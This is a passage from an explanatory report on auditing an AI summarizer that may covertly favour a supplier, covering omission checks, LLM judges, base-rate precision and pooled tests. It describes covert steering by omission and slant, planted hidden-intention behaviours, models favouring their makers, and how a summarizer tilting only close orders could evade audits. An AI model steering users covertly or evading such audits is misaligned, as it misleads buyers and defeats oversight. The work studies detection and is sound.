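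### Political opinions and purchasing decisions

The best test of light steering over a long period found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot built for the study. After a month of ordinary use, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

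Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point figure on its own is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

So political opinions can move a long way, but the covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people it was supposed to persuade, 40% never heard about the policy from it, even after the researchers added features to the site that encouraged talk about economics. When it did mention the policy, it typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, though. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on people whom the argument reached, and people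 with more openings for it were no more persuaded. They suspect that a passing remark in a conversation about something else is a weak form of persuasion.

A summarizer doesn't have to wait for an opening, because the document is about the supplier's record and the buyer has asked to read about it. The chatbot was also arguing against views the voters already held, whereas a buyer may know nothing about March's valves except what is in the summary. Timing may matter too, since a buyer can place an order minutes after reading, while a change in a voter's opinion had to last until the final survey to be measured. In the chatbot experiment, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who'd had an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, although the researchers warn against treating that comparison as causal.

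A slant is also easier to notice when it adds sentences users can object to than when it only omits information. The chatbot had to add sentences to argue against basic income, and users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Some of the differences favour the buyer. Purchasing staff have dealt with their suppliers for years, hear from colleagues on the factory floor, and will find out if the valves keep cracking. Hiring has less of this protection because a rejected candidate never gets the chance to prove the summary wrong.

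*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI advice affected the hiring decisions of 528 people. In each round, participants picked three of five applicants to interview. Two white and two non-white applicants were equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. For high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time without AI advice. With a moderately biased AI, that rose to 75% when the AI favoured white candidates and fell to 25% when it favoured non-white candidates. With a severely biased AI, the figures were about 90% and 9%. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington (2025).

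Participants could have checked the AI's recommendations against the résumés, which stayed on the screen throughout. But recommendations direct a reader's choice more explicitly than summaries do, and the "moderate" bias was not slight. For the high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time in one condition and 26% in the other. The experiment is most useful as an extreme case of a close decision, because the candidates were equally good and their qualifications gave participants no reason to resist even a slight bias.

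### When a small tilt changes the outcome

To calculate the effect of closeness, suppose the favoured supplier in the running example competes for five orders a week, or 250 over a year of 50 working weeks. The documents for each order contain ten adverse facts about that supplier. An honest summarizer reports an average of seven, and the compromised one reports 6.3. The buyer deducts two points from a supplier's score for each adverse fact reported, and the highest score wins the order. Steering therefore raises the favoured supplier's score by an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points per order.

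How many orders that changes depends on how far ahead or behind the supplier would have been with honest summaries:

| Lead over the best rival, with honest summaries | Orders per point of lead | Orders changed per year | Tilt in coverage that changes five orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 10 points behind to 10 ahead | 12.5 | 17.5 | 2 percentage points |
| Spread evenly from 50 points behind to 50 ahead | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10 percentage points |
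| Always at least 30 points behind or ahead | 0 | 0 | None would |

In the first row, the 7-point tilt in coverage changes 7% of the orders. In the last row, the same firms would win even if the summarizer hid all ten adverse facts every time, a change worth 20 points.

The right-hand column gives the sensitivity that an audit needs. If the company is willing to risk five misdirected orders a year, an audit in the close market has to detect a 2-point fall in coverage, which is one missing fact a week out of 50. In the second market, the audit only has to detect a fall five times as large. A company can estimate which situation it is in without knowing anything about the summarizer, by checking how close the scores were in its past decisions. Those scores must come from before the summarizer arrived or from people who read the originals.

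The example treats every fact as worth two points, but the add-back test by Lee and colleagues suggests that this makes the defender's position look stronger than it is. If omitting one caveat can turn a rejection into an order, the summarizer needs fewer omissions than the table implies.

It also assumes that the summarizer tilts every order alike. A summarizer that handles every bidder's documents could predict which contests are close and tilt only those. In the first market, the favoured supplier trails by less than two points on 25 orders a year. If the summarizer hid one extra fact in each, the supplier would win all 25, more than the 17.5 it gains when the summarizer hides 175 facts indiscriminately. Coverage over the year would fall from 70% to 69%, and an audit designed to catch a 2-point tilt would miss it.

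## Finding what a single summary left out

A checker can test a summary's claim that Harrow paid a fine by searching the source for the fine. But if the summary leaves out a fine that Harrow did pay, every sentence in it may still be accurate, and only someone who reads the source will learn that anything is missing.

Language models are much better at finding false claims than at finding omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of medical notes from transcripts of consultations. One note in each pair was sound, and the other had either one missing fact (298 pairs) or one added or altered statement (202 pairs). Eight versions of a model judge scored each note against its transcript. Counting ties as half, the judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs with an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63%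 of pairs with a missing fact, where guessing would score 50%.

An office has no correct version of a summary to compare a suspect one with. When judging notes one at a time, the best of the designs that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound ones, which is little better than flagging at random. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the same weakness outside medicine. A model reviewing lists of acceptable answers beat chance by 0.28 at catching planted extra items, but by only 0.04 at recovering planted omissions. People may catch omissions and errors at more similar rates, though not necessarily at higher ones. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the errors.

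Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for. When asked "does the summary mention the contract limit?", the model can look for the limit and report whether it is there. A *coverage check* replaces the open question with a list of specific ones.

### A coverage check on ten facts

Here is a longer version of the invented Harrow note:

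> Inspectors rejected 4 of 200 Harrow valves for cracks in March; the contract allows 3. A late delivery stopped our assembly line for a day. Harrow still owes us a refund for February's rejects. It says it has repaired its furnace, but our engineers have not yet tested valves made since the repair. Harrow's own records show 96% of orders on time. Harrow will replace the cracked valves free and hold its price until June.

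The checker first splits the note into single facts, decides which of them matter, and labels each as adverse, favourable or qualifying (a caveat on another fact). All ten facts below matter to a buyer. The checker then asks, for each one, whether the summary states or implies it. Suppose two summarizers produce these:

**Summary A:** "Inspectors rejected 4 of 200 Harrow valves for cracks in March, one more than the contract allows. A late delivery stopped our line for a day, though 96% of orders came on time. Harrow says it has repaired its furnace; our engineers have not tested valves made since then."

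**Summary B:** "Harrow delivered 96% of orders on time and will hold its price until June. Inspectors rejected 4 of 200 valves for cracks in March. Harrow will replace them free and says it has repaired its furnace. Our engineers have not tested valves made since."

| Fact in the source | Type | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 valves rejected for cracks | Adverse | Yes | Yes |
| Contract allows 3 | Adverse | Yes | No |
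| Late delivery stopped the line | Adverse | Yes | No |
| Refund still owed | Adverse | No | No |
| Valves untested since the repair | Qualifying | Yes | Yes |
| On-time figure is Harrow's own | Qualifying | No | No |
| Harrow reports a repair | Favourable | Yes | Yes |
| 96% of orders on time | Favourable | Yes | Yes |
| Free replacements | Favourable | No | Yes |
| Price held until June | Favourable | No | Yes |
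| **Overall coverage** | | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Adverse coverage** | | **75%** | **25%** |
| **Favourable coverage** | | **50%** | **100%** |

Both summaries keep six of the ten facts, so their overall coverage is the same. But the share of favourable facts kept minus the share of adverse facts kept is −25 points for A and +75 for B. A single score like this isn't enough to show that B was steered.

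The figures also depend on how the checker splits the source into facts. If it split the first fact into three (the rejection, the numbers and the cracks), B would cover three of six adverse facts, doubling its adverse coverage to 50% even though the summary is the same. The checker should therefore finalize its list of facts before it sees the summary, and split every supplier's documents in the same way. It also needs a rule for implied facts. For example, Summary A doesn't state the contract limit, but a reader can work it out from "one more than the contract allows".

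A coverage check can't detect slant. The reordered and reworded Harrow summaries from earlier kept every fact in the fair summary, so they would get the same score. Detecting that slant requires judging tone and emphasis, which has its own problems.

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) tried scoring by type on openly partisan summaries. Two models summarized 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court rulings, both with no role and in roles such as judge, prosecutor or defence attorney. Other models extracted the facts from each ruling, labelled them favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, and checked which ones each summary included. The score was the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable facts included.

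For criminal cases, summaries written in the role of defence attorney scored 1.2 or 4.1 points in the defence's favour, depending on which model did the checking. Summaries written with no role scored 4.7 and 4.8, so the score failed to identify the summaries written for the defence. Human reviewers did better in a small sample. Three annotators with Swiss legal training rated all the defence summaries by one of the models, o1, as favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries.

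The difference may arise because the defence attorney's instructions were to anticipate and refute counterarguments. A summary that mentions a damaging fact in order to dismiss it gets full credit for including it. A compromised summarizer could likewise mention a supplier's defects only to dismiss them. The labels are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed only moderately on which criminal summaries favoured the defence, and less on their private-law equivalents.

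### Turning missing facts into an alarm

Fox and colleagues built an automated version of the check. One model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note. An audit removes weak or duplicated facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A model then marks each remaining fact as present, partially present or absent in the note, and rechecks any it marked absent.

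Averaging the answers into one coverage score loses most of the information, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the average. Sound notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. On a held-out set of notes, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same answers to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

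On the full set, this rule caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound ones. It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions. Extending it to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but also flagged 35.7% of sound notes, because good notes routinely leave out supporting facts.

A cheaper version puts the whole procedure into one prompt, which tells a model to list the facts and then check them, and lets it reason at length. It caught 36.9% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, and cost about $0.05 a note, roughly a tenth as much as the longer procedure. Unlike the longer procedure, its flags don't show which fact is missing. Its threshold also needs recalibrating for new material. It flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, a rule that would have flagged 44% of the real notes from commercial products in which reviewers had verified no fault.

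Both methods missed nearly all omissions when the omitted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. This matters less for a three-sentence summary, which rarely repeats a fact.

In the running example, the summaries leave out 18.5 adverse facts about the favoured supplier each week, and steering causes only 3.5 of those omissions. A checker that found a quarter of the omissions at random would report four or five a week, and on average steering would have caused fewer than one of them. Only statistics over many summaries can show whether the checker's counts are too high.

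### Changing the source and rescoring the summary

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely the same summary becomes under a language model, rather than asking a model for a verdict. If the source and the summary both say that 4 valves were rejected, changing the source to 9 should make the summary less likely. If the summary never mentions the number, the change should make little difference.

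A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the text before it. For a summary *S* of *T* tokens and a source *X*, the method computes the average log-probability:

*ℓ*(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*sₜ* | *X*, all earlier tokens of *S*)

It does the same with the altered source *X*′ and takes the difference:

Δ = *ℓ*(*S* | *X*) − *ℓ*(*S* | *X*′)

A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests an omission. Suppose a summary has 40 tokens, and changing 4 to 9 cuts the probability of the token "4" from 0.90 to 0.01 without affecting the others. Then Δ = (ln 0.90 − ln 0.01)/40 = 0.11. In a summary of 200 tokens, the same drop would give only 0.02, so a fixed cut-off would treat long and short summaries differently. The full method averages Δ over up to three alterations of each fact, because a single replacement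 can give an odd result.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each pairing a summary that contained a chosen fact with a copy edited to remove it. Karkehabadi and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary with it. Guessing gives 0.5. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open-weight models, while the best competing method, which tests whether the summary logically implies the fact, scored 0.640. With one alteration per fact, the method did best on quantities (0.888), followed by qualifications (0.766) and reasons for decisions (0.719).

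Giving each summary an alteration meant for a different example reduced the scores to about 0.54, so the signal depends on the chosen fact. It also depends partly on wording, since the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 after the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording in the source. In one example, replacing "simple" with "complex" produced the correct ranking, but replacing it with the synonym "straightforward" reversed the order. The method therefore partly measures whether the summary copies the source's words, and a summarizer that rephrases a caveat well could appear to have omitted it.

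Some of the edits had also only made the summary less precise. One replaced "nearly three quarters" of schools with "a large share", so the results are less informative about facts that are omitted entirely. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it, which would save an investigator from having to invent plausible alternatives.

Checking ten facts with three alterations each takes 31 scoring runs, one on the original source and 30 on altered versions. Scoring requires access to a model's token probabilities, but that model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the summary. A purchasing department could use an open-weight model on its own computers, even if its summarizer's supplier discloses nothing. The department would still have to choose the ten facts, which Karkehabadi and colleagues' method doesn't cover.

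### Learning what people usually include

Achir Oukelmoun and colleagues' EmbedKDECheck (2025), a detector for medical summaries, is cheaper still. It treats the embeddings of source and summary passages as points in a space, with similar meanings close together. It then uses kernel density estimation, a standard way of measuring how crowded each part of a space is. In its general form, the density at a source point *x*, given *m* summary points *yⱼ*, is:

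*f*(*x*) = (1/*m*) × Σ *K*(*x* − *yⱼ*)

Here *K* is a function that is highest at zero and decreases with distance. A source passage with few summary points nearby has a low density, so the method flags it as possibly missing from the summary.

Karkehabadi and colleagues built an English version of EmbedKDECheck for their own test, where it had an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing. The test was harsh for a method designed for other material, because the paired summaries often differed by a single phrase. But steering can also depend on a single phrase. "Our engineers have tested the valves" and "our engineers have not tested the valves" would probably have very similar embeddings. The method might detect that a summary had skipped a whole topic, such as deliveries, but it doesn't measure importance and would be just as likely to flag a missing paragraph about parking.

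In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) use clinicians' past summaries to estimate which information in a patient's record is important. They collected 5,000 hospital admissions with summaries that clinicians had written before language models were widespread. GPT-5-mini labelled each of 2.9 million sentences in the records as absent from the clinician's summary, indirectly reflected in it, or directly stated. They then trained a smaller model to predict from a sentence and its context whether a clinician would include its content. For a new patient, that model picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers each one. The system flags any that the summary leaves out.

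Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flags for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one of them confirmed 56.4% of the learned version's flags as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a language model judged importance instead, those figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. When clinicians rejected a flag, it was usually because the sentence didn't matter.

The study did not measure how many omissions the system missed, because that would have required clinicians to read the full records. The reviewers also saw a short model-written explanation with each flag, and the study included no decoy flags to test how readily they would confirm a bad one.

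Each check took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, so checking a thousand summaries a week would cost $30 to $130. Labelling the past records was a one-time cost of $678. A purchasing department could probably afford this, but it would need to have kept enough summaries from before it started using the summarizer.

### Who decides what matters

Every coverage check depends on a view of what a good summary should contain. An organization can write that view down as rules, get it from a model, or learn it from past human summaries. If the view is biased differently for different suppliers, the check can hide favouritism or create a false appearance of it. This is more dangerous than a bias that affects all suppliers alike, which mostly makes the check less sensitive.

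Anyone can read written rules, and they also make grading more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without written criteria, their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, a different pair of models grading a larger set of details reached 0.662, though some of the improvement may come from the change of models and details. Even with criteria, grades can depend on how much context the grader has. A physician who regraded ten facts that the check had treated as critical agreed at first that one was critical, and that six were after considering more of the context.

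Whoever writes the rules can bias them. A purchasing manager who takes commissions from a supplier with sound valves but a terrible delivery record could plausibly argue that late deliveries are too minor to include. Anyone who compromises a summarizer and knows the rules can also make it omit only facts that the rules don't cover.

Asking a second model whether a summary left out anything important takes less work, but its answer may be unreliable. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were highly consistent in what they kept when they summarized, and largely agreed with one another, but their choices matched human views of importance only weakly. They also could not rate importance directly. A second model may therefore approve an omission because it would have left out the same fact. If it comes from the same supplier as the summarizer,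 it might also share a hidden preference.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher et al., 2024) uses a model less directly, to measure how much each fact affects a simulated diagnosis. Its results broadly agreed with clinical experts' judgments. A buyer could similarly remove one fact and see whether a simulated purchasing decision changes. The buyer would have to repeat each simulation many times, because the model that Lee and colleagues used as an investor changed 7% of its verdicts when given the same filing again.

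*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a model score each source sentence for importance and for coverage, then uses labelled examples to set the two cut-offs together.

The method aims to guarantee that, averaged over all documents, no more than a chosen share of omissions goes unflagged. With that share set at 15%, it had to show reviewers 26% to 72% of the source sentences, and it did worst on long documents. In a small trial with three clinicians, the share of omissions that reached the reviewer's attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer.

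A guarantee about the average miss rate gives little protection against favouritism. If 5% of documents concern one supplier, and the check misses every omission in those but only 10% of omissions in the rest, the overall miss rate is 14.5%, which is still within the limit. Bedi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups.

Past human summaries show what people did under real conditions, including their mistakes. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from its transcript, most often because facts were missing. If buyers spent years leaving out Harrow's late deliveries because they liked its sales representative, a model trained on their summaries could learn to treat those deliveries as unimportant. It would then approve a summarizer that left them out. Removing supplier names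 before training would help, though a product or factory can identify a supplier almost as well as a name can. As with the baseline, the suspect summarizer's own output has to stay out of the training data.

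## Judging slant in a single summary when steering is rare

Catching slant, such as the claim that Harrow "narrowly missed" the defect limit, requires judging the wording. For a thousand summaries a week, a second language model, the *judge*, will usually do this. The organization gives the judge a text and a description of what counts as manipulation, and asks for a short analysis ending in yes or no.

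A judge can score well in tests and still be wrong about nearly every summary it flags in an office, mostly because test sets contain many manipulated texts, while an office's summaries may contain very few.

### Ten planted behaviours

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested judges on "hidden intentions", covert, goal-directed patterns in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do. They drew ten categories from research on persuasion and got two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, to act out each one on chosen topics. They used only role instructions, which software switched on when the topic came up, and did not retrain the models.

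| Category | Example of the planted behaviour | Missed by GPT-4.1 when told the category | Missed when not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Evasive answers about AI | 23% | 96% |
| Authority bias | False credentials on legal questions | 3% | 3% |
| Safetyism | Refusing harmless questions about pizza | 1% | 32% |
| Simulated consensus | Invented agreement about intermittent fasting | 0% | 10% |
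| Unsafe coding | Security holes in Python programs | 6% | 28% |
| Commercial manipulation | Promoting Mercedes to people asking about cars | 32% | 4% |
| Political manipulation | Far-right views in answers on immigration | 2% | 1% |
| Selective personalisation | Agreeing with users about electric cars to please them | 20% | 17% |
| Emotional manipulation | Making vulnerable users feel guilty about food | 16% | 10% |
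| Disinformation and bias | False claims about China | 12% | 2% |

The test set had 4,000 prompts, 400 per category. Half triggered the behaviour, and the rest got a normal answer. Three annotators checked a tenth of the answers, and their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

The judges saw each question with its answer. In one version of the test, the instructions described the category in play. In another, they asked about hidden intentions in general, which is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Srivastav and colleagues also gave three of the judges all ten definitions at once. These are the average error rates for those three:

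| Judge | Told the category | Given all ten | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% missed, 10% false alarms | 9% missed, 29% false alarms | 20% missed, 19% false alarms |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% missed, 11% false alarms | 18% missed, 21% false alarms | 27% missed, 10% false alarms |
| o3 | 22% missed, 10% false alarms | 33% missed, 13% false alarms | 52% missed, 3% false alarms |

Greater capability did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4.1 but missed more, and o3, which reasons at length before answering, missed over half the manipulation when nobody told it what to look for. Under the same condition, Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the normal answers. The researchers read the reasoning of another judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative answers away as harmless.

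Strategic vagueness accounts for most of the difference in GPT-4.1's miss rate between when it was told the category and when it was not. Without that category, it missed about 10% when told and 12% when not told. Not knowing the category had a larger effect on false alarms, which nearly doubled. The vagueness result is still a problem for detecting slant, because a summarizer can slant a text just by hedging. Even with general instructions that included looking for "vague, ambiguous, or overly cautious phrasing", GPT-4.1 missed 96% of strategic vagueness and GPT-5.4 missed 99.5%.

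Commercial manipulation is the category most like favouring a supplier. In this category, a precise description reduced GPT-4.1's false flags from 32% to 13% but increased its misses from 4% to 32%.

All the planted manipulation was overt, and none of the tasks involved summarizing. An answer that promotes Mercedes whenever someone asks about cars is far more conspicuous than a summary that calls a breach narrow, so detection rates for subtle steering should be lower than these figures. An office has the advantage of being able to show the judge the source document as well. That should help with altered wording, but judges have done little better than chance at noticing omitted facts, even when given the source.

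Detection works much better against a narrow, known target. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to find advertisements that a language model had blended into a search assistant's answers. The best detectors were very effective and mostly stayed so when the advertising style changed, although detectors that needed less computation did not. But these detectors work by locating the promoted product in the text. Locating the supplier's name in a summary of its audit would not reveal slant, because the summary names the supplier whether or not it is slanted.

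### Why most alarms are false

Let *π* be the prevalence of steering, *t* the share of steered summaries that the judge catches, and *f* the share of clean summaries that it falsely flags. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged summary is steered:

P(steered | flagged) = P(flagged | steered) × P(steered) / P(flagged)

The judge can flag a summary correctly, with probability *tπ*, or falsely, with probability *f*(1 − *π*). The bottom of the fraction is the sum of the two, so:

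precision = *tπ* / (*tπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

When not told the category, GPT-4.1 caught 80% of steered summaries and falsely flagged 19% of clean ones. If 1% of 1,000 summaries were steered, a judge with these rates would catch 8 of the 10 steered summaries and flag about 188 of the 990 clean ones. Only 8 of its 196 alarms, or about 4%, would be correct.

For half the alarms to be correct, the judge must raise as many true alarms as false ones. Setting *tπ* equal to *f*(1 − *π*) gives *f* = *tπ*/(1 − *π*), which is the last column here:

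| Prevalence | Correct alarms per 1,000 summaries | False alarms per 1,000 summaries | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for half to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 95 | 81% | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 171 | 32% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 8 | 188 | 4% | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 190 | 0.4% | 0.08% |

Every row describes the same judge. On a balanced test set, four out of five of its alarms are correct. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about one in 240 is correct, and the judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 19% to roughly 0.08% for half of its alarms to be correct. In the running example, steering changes three or four summaries in a thousand, so about 1.5% of alarms would be correct even if the judge caught those omissions as easily as it catches overt manipulation.

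Computer security has had this problem for decades. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that software that watches networks for intruders needs an extremely low false-alarm rate because attacks are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his argument and reports that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, while a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision for rare events, but warns that even precision misleads if the test set contains too many of those events.

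A judge that seldom raises an alarm has better precision. At a prevalence of 1%, about 14% of o3's alarms would be correct when it is not told the category, the highest share for any combination of judge and instructions in the error-rate table above. For every thousand summaries, an investigator would get about 35 alarms, a manageable number, of which about 5 would be correct. The judge would miss about half of the 10 steered summaries.

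### What this means for bans on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. Srivastav and colleagues argue that such a ban relies on someone being able to reliably detect manipulation, and that current methods can't do this when manipulation is rare and its form unknown. They conclude that detection alone is not enough to enforce the ban. They suggest combining detection with changes to training, monitoring of models in use, audits across many outputs and stronger governance.

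Their argument is convincing for verdicts on single outputs. Newer judges may have lower false-alarm rates, but at a prevalence of 1%, a judge like GPT-4.1 would need to cut its rate more than twentyfold for even half its alarms to be correct. People also disagree about where helpful persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a better judge would not remove that difficulty.

But a regulator or a purchasing department may only need to know whether the system favours somebody, not which answers were manipulative or which summaries were steered. A judge that is often wrong about individual texts can still help to answer that question, because it is about rates.

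### Using verdicts as noisy measurements

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. If *p* is the share of summaries that the judge flags, the estimated share that are steered is:

*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The judge in the worked example flags 19.6% of summaries when 1% are steered. The correction gives a steered share of (0.196 − 0.19)/(0.80 − 0.19), or about 1%, even though 96% of the alarms are false. A single week is too short for a reliable estimate, because chance typically moves the number of alarms by about 12 and the steering adds only 6. The verdicts become useful when an analyst adds them up over many summaries.

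The correction also depends on accurate error rates. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 20% and the organization believes it is 19%, the formula will give a steering rate of 1.6% when no summaries are steered. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point would take about 5,900 summaries that people had checked and found clean. In one case from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 labelled examples were enough for an estimate with a range of 10 percentage points, which is far too wide here.

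Comparing suppliers avoids part of this problem. If the summarizer steers 10% of its summaries about one supplier and none about the others, the judge will flag about 25% of the summaries about that supplier and 19% of the rest. If the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, the difference is evidence of steering even when the exact rates are unknown.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found a real tilt this way. The study had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable each answer was. On average, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker more favourably. The effect ranged from 0.148 for xAI to 0.036 for OpenAI, on a scale where 1 means complete favour toward the maker and complete disfavour toward its rivals. Finke and Casper call such effects "undetectable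 through normal interactions". The models were answering questions about news stories, and nobody had planted a tilt of known size, so the study can't show how small a tilt the method would catch.

### When the judge's errors depend on the supplier

The comparison works only if the judge's error rates do not depend on the beneficiary. If the judge falsely flags 25% of clean summaries about one supplier and 19% of those about the others, an honest summarizer will appear to be steering. Leniency toward the favoured supplier can hide real steering. If the judge's false-alarm rate for that supplier is 12% instead of 19%, it will flag about 19% of the supplier's summaries when a tenth of them are steered, and the two groups will look the same.

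The correction can make such errors worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw verdicts from a judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Dividing by *t* − *f* magnifies any mismatch, especially when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. A purchasing department would therefore have people label one sample of summaries about the suspected beneficiary and another about comparable suppliers.

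Current judges respond to names. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon give the writing in four documents a mark out of 10, changing only the name in the filename. Each model marked each version 152 times. On one document, changing the name moved Sonnet's average mark by up to 0.85 points. With Gemini, using "Chen" instead of "Sergey" lowered the mark by 0.35 on one document and raised it by 0.24 on another, so the average effect over all four was close to zero. The effects may not cancel out for a supplier whose documents are nearly all of one kind, such as valve inspections. However, the names in Popov's test indicated who wrote or supplied the text, and a judge might respond differently to the name of a firm that the text is about.

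An earlier experiment shows a more consistent bias. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models agreed less with the same statements when told that a person from China had written them. Reading a judge's explanations is unlikely to reveal such a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels about who wrote a text shifted judges' verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned those labels when explaining their decisions.

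Finke and Casper's design protects against much of this. Every company's models discussed the same stories, so a judge that was harsh on xAI would mark down all answers about xAI, whichever model wrote them. The judges also weren't told which model had written each answer, and a separate test found no sign that they favoured their own makers. An office with one summarizer has no other models' summaries to compare with its own.

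A purchasing department can hide supplier names from the AI judge that scores its summaries for slant. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias toward countries in international conflicts, reports that masking the countries' identities changed the judge's scores only slightly, and that a second judge from a different model family supported the same main conclusions. The department could run both checks, but it should mask supplier names only after the summarizer has written its summaries, because if a name triggers the steering, masking it in the source would switch the steering off.

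## Adding up weak evidence over many summaries

In the running example, steering cuts coverage of the favoured supplier's 50 weekly adverse facts from 70% to 63%, or from an average of 35 facts to 31.5. An honest summarizer's weekly count typically varies by about three facts by chance, so the purchasing department can learn almost nothing from a single week with 31. Over 12 weeks and 600 facts, the honest count averages 420 and the steered one 378. Chance typically moves that total by only about 11, and an honest summarizer would fall at least 42 facts below its average roughly once in ten thousand such periods.

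A *pooled test* is a statistical test that combines weak evidence from many summaries. It assesses whether the summarizer is steering overall, not whether any one summary was steered. After 12 weeks, 222 facts about the favoured supplier are missing and steering accounts for about 42 of them, but the test can't identify which ones.

### How many facts the test needs

Suppose an honest summarizer keeps each fact with probability *p*, independently of the others, and steering lowers that probability by *δ*, the amplitude. After *n* facts, steering has removed *nδ* of them on average. The standard deviation of the count, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). It grows more slowly than *n* because lucky and unlucky omissions partly cancel out. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore:

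*nδ* / √(*np*(1 − *p*)) = *δ*√*n* / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Halving the amplitude halves this ratio, and restoring it takes four times as many facts, so the number of facts needed grows as 1/*δ*².

To get an actual number, the department has to choose a false-alarm rate, here 1%, and a *power*, the probability of catching steering that is really there, here 90%. On a bell curve, 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, and 10% fall more than 1.28 above it. The alarm threshold therefore has to be 2.33 standard deviations below the honest average, and the steered average another 1.28 below the threshold. With an honest rate *p*₀ and a steered rate *p*₁, this means:

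*nδ* = 2.33√(*np*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.28√(*np*₁(1 − *p*₁))

Dividing by √*n*, squaring, and putting in 70% and 63% gives:

*n* = (2.33 × 0.458 + 1.28 × 0.483)² / 0.07² ≈ 580

At 50 facts a week, that takes 12 weeks. Smaller tilts take much longer:

| Coverage under steering | Amplitude | Adverse facts needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 7 points | 580 | 12 weeks |
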